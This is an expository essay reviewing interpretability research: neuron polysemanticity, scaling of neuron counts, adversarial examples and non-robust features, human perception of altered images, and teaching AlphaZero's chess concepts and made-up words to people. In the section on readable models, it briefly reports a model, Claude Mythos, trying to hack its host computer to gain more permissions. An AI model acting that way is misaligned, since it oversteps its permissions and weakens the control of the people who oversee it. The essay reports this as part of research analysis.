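The second arrangement has a lower loss, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. Superposition doesn't cause this, because the model isn't spreading features over several neurons. When the researchers trained networks whose neurons usually fired alone, the neurons were still polysemantic. The calculation doesn't require A and B to have anything in common, so recursive generalization can't fully explain polysemantic neurons either.

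### Larger models use more neurons

The figure of 2.9 per cent came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It let the loss rise by at most 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

The share falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token is about twenty times as high. The same happened in every family of "dense" models, which have no separate experts:

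| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For human understanding, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A person who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years to cover a single token. Nobody would work that way, since the same neurons recur from token to token and most questions concern only a few of them. Still, the size argument applies even when each neuron can be understood, because there are too many for a person to go through.

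The comparison slightly overstates the trend. Larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount, which makes the standard stricter for them. The study also counts neurons but does not cover what they mean, so it is evidence about whether a short list of neurons is enough and does not test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure. The group says it is working on a labelling study to do that.

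Besides the experts that the router picks, the Goodfire model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, it found that the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. It also found that ranking all the neurons together could achieve the same loss with 12 per cent.

The other finding is about experts in general, whose neurons look unusually selective in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting, which narrows the range of tokens each neuron receives. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's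 model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### Which texts, and how strong an activation

A neuron's description can only be as good as the texts that researchers tried. Shone and Dunlap list, among the original reasons for abandoning neurons, an earlier finding that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, presses this point against Goodfire. Interpretability matters most for behaviour that nobody expected, so ordinary documents are the least informative place to test it. The post suggests harder material:

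- invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- nonsense text, and odd strings that are known to make models misbehave
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards

It also proposes the standard that an explanation should give people more information about what the model will do than the prompt does.

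Goodfire's tests partly answer this objection. A model given only the descriptions wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions apply beyond the texts used to produce them. But a text that activates the Colorado neuron shows only that the neuron responds to Colorado, and doesn't rule out that something in a jailbreak would activate it too.

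The strength of the activation matters as much as the choice of text. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when researchers examine only their strongest activations, so they divided each neuron's range into 11 equal bands and sampled evenly from all of them. Cammarata's figures are based mainly on strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their activations. The choice of which activations to examine explains part of the gap between a median of 0 out of 14 and "90 per cent have one main job". Judging the poles separately also contributes, because a neuron with one job at each pole then counts as two successes.

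Cammarata finds that the things a neuron responds to weakly are mostly related to its main subject. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to his campaign hats and his associates. If that holds generally, weak activations make a neuron's meaning less precise but don't change its subject.

Whether they matter is a separate question. Under a scaling law in which loss falls by a fifth for every tenfold increase in size, a seemingly small rise in loss of 2.9 per cent would be like making the model a quarter smaller. The average also doesn't show how the damage is spread across tokens. For a model with a loss of 2, the rise averages 0.058 per token, which could mean that every prediction gets very slightly worse, or that one token in a hundred becomes about 330 times less likely while the others stay the same.

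### Who decides what counts as one concept

Every percentage in this dispute depends on somebody's judgement about whether two things are related. Cammarata admits that the figures change with decisions like whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. Such decisions can matter a lot, as the John neuron shows. It mixes hacking with scripture if judged by what activates it, but has the single job of producing a name if judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1 per cent is based on output and measures what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so it cannot confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, which concerns a neuron's jobs over many texts.

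People may be too generous in judging that a neuron's examples share a meaning, because they are good at inventing connections. Someone determined to find one could say that cats and cars both have faces. Cammarata has some protection against this, because one can watch a neuron go from responding to "iy" to responding to "do it yourself" during training, and a story made up afterwards would not match that record. Testing whether descriptions predict activations on new text also helps. A blind comparison would help too. Graders could try to tell lists of examples from real neurons apart from lists that combine examples from two neurons chosen at random. If they called 90 per cent of the random lists coherent too, the original figure would mean little.

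People can also be too strict in judging whether part of a network has a single meaning. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a hypothetical researcher who knows little physics and is studying a direction in a model that tracks entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Entropy rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic, although physicists would see one quantity. On this view, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the person studying it as well as on the neuron, and the count of unreadable neurons could fall because people learned something, even if the network stayed the same.

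Cammarata reports that an automated tool attributed several unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analysed only the words before that point.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

If most neurons do have meanings people can state, one major obstacle to explaining models is smaller than it seemed, because researchers could study a model's own parts without a second network that may distort them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this approach on safety tasks in open models. Neurons picked for their meaning detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped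 an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. These results are useful for partial explanations, which don't require every neuron to have a clear meaning.

A full explanation would also have to cover how the parts work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is encouraging because each neuron's contribution makes sense, but it also means that no single neuron holds the answer. 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact in any way that matters, but somebody has to find the ones that do. Transformers also have attention, which needs explaining too.

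A correct label can still mislead people about what a part does. Astral Codex Ten describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to give itself more permissions. Researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code and suppressed them to try to stop this behaviour, but the model became more aggressive. The labels were correct, but the model had apparently been using these features to recognise risky actions and hold back from them.

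Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) lists the new priorities as monitoring, tracing the causes of bad behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise. The reasons for the change include real incidents that need investigating and newer models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons make the new priorities urgent, and they would apply even if people could read every neuron.

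Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent of poles, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons. Some may be noise, and others may only require a better tool to understand, as the Titanic neuron did. Some might track a property as real as entropy for which people have no concept yet, and those would look just like noise.

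## Whether models rely on features people cannot perceive

A pattern that looks like noise to people may still carry information. Researchers can look for such patterns in image classifiers by altering a photograph in ways nobody notices and checking whether the classifier's label changes. In a famous case, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it "gibbon" after tiny changes across the picture. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

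To alter a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's scores. It moves the pixels slightly in the direction that favours the wrong class, and repeats this while keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit, such as two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Other classifiers often mislabel the altered photograph too, even ones with a different design and different training data.

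### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because classifiers often respond to real regularities in photographs that people don't see. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts the class equally well. Many researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to flaws in the classifiers, such as fitting chance patterns in the training data.

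Their definitions apply to a task with two classes. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*) is a feature's value for the image *x*, scaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

- **Usefulness:** the average of *y* · *f*(*x*)
- **Robust usefulness:** the average of the lowest value that *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) can take, where δ is any permitted change to the image

A feature is useful if the first number is positive, and robust if the second is also positive. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a permitted change to the image can make it point to the wrong class.

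Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its robust usefulness equals its usefulness minus the most a permitted change can move it. A feature with a usefulness of 0.5 that can be moved by at most 0.1 has a robust usefulness of 0.4, while one with a usefulness of 0.3 that can be moved by at most 1 has a robust usefulness of −0.7.

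These definitions don't mention people, but researchers choose permitted changes too small to affect what people see in the picture. A feature that such a change can reverse is therefore probably not one that people use. Goh also found a weakness in the definition. It counts a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as a useful, non-robust feature, although all the mixture's information comes from the robust part.

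### Training a classifier on labels that look wrong

The decisive experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and ships. It had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and alter the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the photograph as the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "frog".
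4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. Test the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The researchers chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as making "frog" the target for every dog. They also repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
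|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because the classifier got 43.7 per cent right even though everything a person can see in its training photographs points to the wrong answer. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have called dogs "frog" and scored close to zero. It can only have learned what frogs look like from the alterations, so these must contain something that real photographs of frogs also contain.

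Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. On this view, a method that tidies an explanation to make it look sensible hides part of what the model uses. The conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed, because it assumes that people couldn't understand a non-robust feature even if someone isolated and described it.

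### What the alterations contain

An alteration might also slightly strengthen features that people can see. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with ten provably robust features. A simple classifier using only these features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target photographs, so visible features explain some of that result. After training on the fixed-rule photographs, it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

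Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels without any alterations at all. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, kept the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and gave them its mistaken labels. A new classifier trained only on these reached 49.7 per cent on the real test. Wallace's explanation is that the labels came from a trained model and so carry information about what it had learned. (Language models can also pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to them.)

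Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this information must consist of useful features. A half-trained classifier might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, and a new classifier could learn this genuine clue from the mistake. The reply is fair, but a green background is visible to people, so Wallace's result shows that learning from labels that look wrong doesn't prove that a classifier uses hidden features. The case for hidden features depends on the fixed-rule experiment, in which the visible clues were misleading.

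Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that would fool one classifier while leaving ten others correct. These alterations produced the intended mistake in a newly trained classifier only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for standard alterations. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations. The new classifier learned what a person would have learned from the pictures, following the false rule (dogs are frogs) 71 per cent of the time and getting only 2.8 per cent of the real labels right.

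Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. These bugs are also a problem for a full explanation, because they affect what the model does but may have no cause more general than chance details of its training.

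### Useful for one kind of training

If non-robust features are real properties of photographs, other ways of learning from photographs should be able to use them. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), using three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They built one set of images containing mainly the robust features of a trained classifier and another containing mainly the non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned.

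With robust features, every method achieved at least 79 per cent of its accuracy with ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but the worst method achieved only 31 per cent with non-robust features. Adversarial examples also fooled networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but seldom fooled networks that had learned in another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They also built datasets of robust features, largely by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, and found that these gave classifiers little protection against stronger attacks. Removing non-robust features from the data may therefore not be enough to prevent adversarial examples.

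This makes non-robust features less interesting as discoveries about the world, but an explanation of a classifier that learned from labels must still include them, because the classifier responds to them. Similarly, if a student passes exams by picking the longest answers, an explanation of the student's marks has to mention answer length, even though the student isn't learning the subject.

### Ordinary features that interfere

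Superposition, in which features share neurons, offers a less mysterious explanation of why the alterations look like noise. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, and an attacker can exploit this by raising many of them slightly at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the gibbon feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the gibbon feature, half its full strength, although the picture contains nothing like a gibbon. Ordinary photographs rarely activate so many overlapping features together.

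Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that their tiny networks became easier to attack as superposition increased, but they hesitated to say how far this applied to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how rare the features were. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features sat in opposed pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs as well as normal ones, which makes networks more robust, also reduced superposition.

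For ResNet18, a real image classifier, only indirect evidence was available. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions have less superposition. Attacked images also activated more autoencoder features, with an average of 351 in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for unattacked images. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to superposition.

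Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. Their ResNet18 results also fit Ilyas and colleagues' account. A network that has learned to ignore non-robust features has fewer features to store, so it would have less superposition even if superposition did not cause the vulnerability.

The two accounts have different consequences for human understanding. If Gorton and Lewis are right, an alteration looks meaningless because it combines tiny amounts of many unrelated features, each of which might be as ordinary as fur or a curved edge. People would then have trouble perceiving the combination, but they could still understand its parts.

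The 2026 neuron findings make this explanation less certain. Cammarata argues that large networks show little sign of superposition and that nearly all the late neurons in a retrained InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. If that is right, and superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the retrained network should be much harder to fool than the original. Attacking both networks with equally small changes to the input images would test this.

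However, the findings don't rule out interference. Cammarata's figures are based mainly on strong activations, while an attack can work by adding up many weak ones. A neuron can respond strongly to only one feature in ordinary photographs and still respond weakly to hundreds of others.

### What people can detect

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a classifier had given an image. Many of the images were nonsense patterns that the classifier had confidently named, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. Given the classifier's label and a random alternative, people chose the classifier's label 74 per cent of the time. When they had 48 labels to choose from, 88 per cent of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

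The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that a person needed only two matches out of 48 to count as agreeing with the classifier, and that 45 per cent of people answering at random would have met that standard. On average, people matched the classifier on about 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent by chance.

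Dujmović and colleagues also tested people with more plausible alternative labels. For an image of a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Average agreement with the classifier fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People were probably using colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the classifier picked one label out of 1,000 with near certainty.

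These experiments measure whether people can predict a model's output, not whether they can state or use the feature behind it. They also provide little evidence about hidden features, because most of the images contained visible patterns. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They note that in many such pictures the change is too small to alter any pixel on a screen. When people fail to see such a change, the failure reflects the limits of eyes and monitors, not the concepts people use to recognise animals.

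In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested alterations just large enough for a screen to show. They made two versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, altering one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People looked at both for as long as they liked and chose the one that was more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their answers depended on the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

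When images were changed by at most two brightness steps, people chose the version that the alteration favoured on 52 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network not used to design the alterations made the same choice on 85.3 per cent. The human effect was tiny but statistically reliable across nearly 400 people, and it grew with larger changes. If each judgement were independent and had a 52 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote would need about 1,700 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time.

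This is a very weak ability to predict whether a feature is present. It gives no sign that people could say what they were responding to or reason with it, but it is evidence against the idea that people cannot detect these signals at all. However, the part of the signal that influences people may not be the part that matters most to the network. In a further experiment, people responded more to alterations from a type of network that concentrates its changes along edges, which people already use to recognise objects.

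### Neither signal nor noise

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that non-robust features could be artefacts, a possibility he thinks the debate has overlooked. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, can add bright rings to a photograph. A viewer might mistake the rings for part of the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to tell where the light was coming from.

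On this view, non-robust features could help a classifier get the right answer without being properties of the animals in the pictures. Whether to rely on them would depend on where they come from and what people want to use them for. Buckner notes that early image generators produced checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to a particular step in the computation and could then predict and reduce them.

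Studying the same data with very different methods can help identify artefacts, since a pattern that appears with only one kind of method probably comes from the method. Li and colleagues didn't set out to test Buckner's idea, but their results are relevant to it. They found non-robust features in networks of several designs, which suggests that the features don't come from any one design. The features mostly stop being useful when the training method changes, which suggests that training with labels helps to create them.

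Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that some features are real but beyond human senses. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that people can't. But people know these contrasts exist and can explain why they matter to other birds, so a real feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an alien concept.

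### Unnoticed or unavailable

Tools can make some hidden features visible to people. Another reply to Ilyas and colleagues described classifiers that used only the finest detail in photographs. The filtered pictures looked plain grey to people, yet the classifiers identified about half of them correctly from 1,000 classes. Increasing the contrast made the patterns visible. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as further evidence that models learn from data that seems meaningless to people, but it also shows that a feature can be invisible only because of how it is displayed.

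Other features would stay invisible on any display and still be easy to explain. Suppose a classifier responded to whether an odd number of 1,000 scattered pixels were bright. Nobody could see this at a glance, but the sentence describing it tells people exactly what the feature is. To show that a feature is unavailable to humans in principle, researchers would need evidence of several things:

- The model relies on the feature, so that removing it or inserting it changes the output in a predictable way.
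- Networks trained separately also use it, which makes it unlikely to be a bug in one set of weights.
- It doesn't break down into ordinary features that happen to interfere.
- It has a compact description in some form. If it has none, the obstacle applies to every mind and not only to human ones.
- People still can't predict it, describe it or reason with it after long training with the best available displays.

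The relabelling experiment provides some evidence for the first two. The experiments on people provide little evidence for the last, because they tested volunteers with little or no training. Zhou and Firestone found that even in those short sessions, people got better with practice at matching labels to images that looked like television static. If people failed after years of teaching, this would show only that those teaching methods hadn't worked. A stronger argument would start from a known limit on human thought, such as how many interacting quantities a person can consider at once, and show that every usable description of the feature exceeds it.

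## Whether people can be taught a model's concepts

One way to test whether people can understand a concept is to try to teach it to them. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, successful teaching would move a concept from the set only the machine has to the set it shares with people. An alien concept would stay in the first set however well it was taught. Researchers have tried to teach a model's concepts to chess grandmasters, invented words for what a model has learned, and trained models to describe activations in plain English.

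### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and models sort the world into different concepts, and expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the neuron tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind researchers that they still have to find out where the two concepts differ.

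Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words tend to settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. They think that a complete map of a network's circuits would be too detailed and that tests of its behaviour alone are too general. New words can also combine with old ones. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from the word "house", which they couldn't do with a paragraph-long definition of a house.

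Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if people use enough of them, but argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to think and talk with. This concession weakens the claim in their paper's title. The Dutch word "gezelligheid" has no English equivalent, but they explain it in a few words as warmth and cosiness in company, sometimes with friendship. If every machine concept were like that, new words would save time but wouldn't help people understand anything they couldn't understand before.

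Hewitt and colleagues have a stronger answer to the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve and come to think more like humans. They expect it to widen wherever models overtake people, because people can't yet have the knowledge behind a skill they lack. Besides having a name for such a concept, a learner must be close enough to it to grasp it with help. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called this range the "zone of proximal development".

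### Looking for new chess ideas

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because it learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless correspond to something in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the network for concepts that human players lack.

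AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, with a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines from the same tree. They assumed that a concept is a direction in activation space, written as a list of numbers **v**, and that multiplying **v** by the activations entry by entry and adding up the results measures how much of the concept a position contains. They then searched for the list with the smallest total size,

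|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + |*v*₃| + …

that met this condition at every step *t* of the line:

**v** · **z**ₜ(preferred) ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ(inferior)

**z**ₜ stands for the network's activations at step *t*. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working version needs an extra constraint to exclude it, such as a minimum margin. Keeping the total small pushes most entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The main advantage over a probe is that nobody had to name a concept in advance.

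Schut and colleagues focused on advanced ideas by using positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. Most of the directions they found could still have been familiar, useless or specific to a single position, so they applied two filters.

The teachability filter used an early copy of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions in which the concept's direction favoured AlphaZero's preferred line at every step. They chose a copy that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the best remaining concepts, brief training on a few prototypes taught the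 student as much as tens of thousands of steps of ordinary training, and sometimes far more.

For the novelty filter, the researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's set always gave the better match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in a hundred passed both filters.

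"Novel" therefore means only that AlphaZero's games express a concept better than human games do, as measured inside AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster could know the concept well but seldom have a reason to play it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may be similar to known ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, but applied in positions where people wouldn't think of them.

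### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had each held a world title took part. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random. They didn't name or describe the concepts to the players, or tell them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

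| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Each player worked on different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of them, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems inconsistent with the scores. Eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. A gain of this size would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

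One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen, normally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

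People can follow that explanation and check it by playing through the moves. The concept that supposedly links this puzzle to others is much harder to state. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero sacrifices a pawn near its own king to gain space. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what unites the examples for AlphaZero. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none out of four puzzles to solving two out of four.

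### Imitation or understanding

Since the final puzzles were new, the players can't simply have memorised AlphaZero's moves. But instead of the concepts, they may have learned a general distrust of natural moves from seeing AlphaZero reject them repeatedly. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas routinely.

The researchers could have tested whether the grandmasters learned specific concepts or a general attitude by adding a control like the one they used for the student network. A second group of grandmasters would study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then take the same final test. If that group improved as much, the lessons would have taught a general attitude. The study reports no such group, and one would be hard to recruit because so few players reach this level. Another test would include positions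 where the move that looks typical of the concept is a mistake. A player who had grasped the idea should know when it doesn't apply and avoid the mistakes that someone who had only picked up a style would make.

The grandmasters gained at most two of the four kinds of access that people can have to a feature. They got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices and at using the idea in play, but neither they nor the researchers could state precisely what the idea was. Chess players often learn from examples in this way, and the skill is still real. An explanation of AlphaZero would need more than this skill, including evidence that AlphaZero relies on the direction the researchers found. The condition they imposed ensures only that the direction correlates with AlphaZero's choices, so AlphaZero might make the same moves if someone deleted the direction.

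In the dispute about alien concepts, the result supports the claim that a few exceptional people can learn some knowledge that seems to have been unique to the machine. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach and looked only for ones that form a single straight direction. The five concepts on which players failed to improve aren't good evidence that some concepts can't be taught, since each lesson consisted of four examples and no discussion. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them try their own moves to see how AlphaZero would reply. This could show players why the natural move fails, which a fixed list of solutions often doesn't.

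Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, and a grandmaster can win by finding the right move even if nobody can explain why it is right. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an excerpt from the journalist Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the excerpt points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unsatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to colleagues.

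Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on applying AI to physics, expects that computers will produce solutions, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". He considers it unacceptable but thinks it can be avoided, because new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, might break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote both the AlphaZero study and the argument for new words, now aims to teach people at least some of what networks have learned. Neither claims that people will be able to learn all of it.

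### Asking a model what a word means

Language models have an advantage over AlphaZero as teachers because people can ask them questions. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used this to study made-up words. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and adjusted only that word's embedding, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. They did this until using the word in a request produced the kind of answer they wanted, such as a flattering or very short one. They used 2,100 training examples for each word.

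They then asked Gemma what the word meant. Training had included no definitions, yet Gemma described a word for incorrect answers as meaning answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. To check such reports, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's own account of it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They tried both one-word synonyms and longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies to a dozen questions. The table gives the share of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples that each version closed:

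| What the new word stood for | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

An average of 83 per cent is impressive for a model that nobody had taught to define anything. Gemma did poorly on some concepts, though, including one that "use the word 'like' a lot" would have defined perfectly. That concept is easy to put into words, so when a model fails to describe something it has learned, it may just be bad at describing it.

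The score of 127 per cent for wrong answers shows a weakness in the test. The description told Gemma to be confused or unhelpful, reply with a random word or string of characters, and make spelling mistakes. Such answers will score highly for wrongness whatever kind of wrong answer the word originally stood for. The test measures behavioural faithfulness on a single scale, so a description can pass without matching the concept.

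Some of the synonyms had effects that people would not have predicted. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this "machine-only synonyms".

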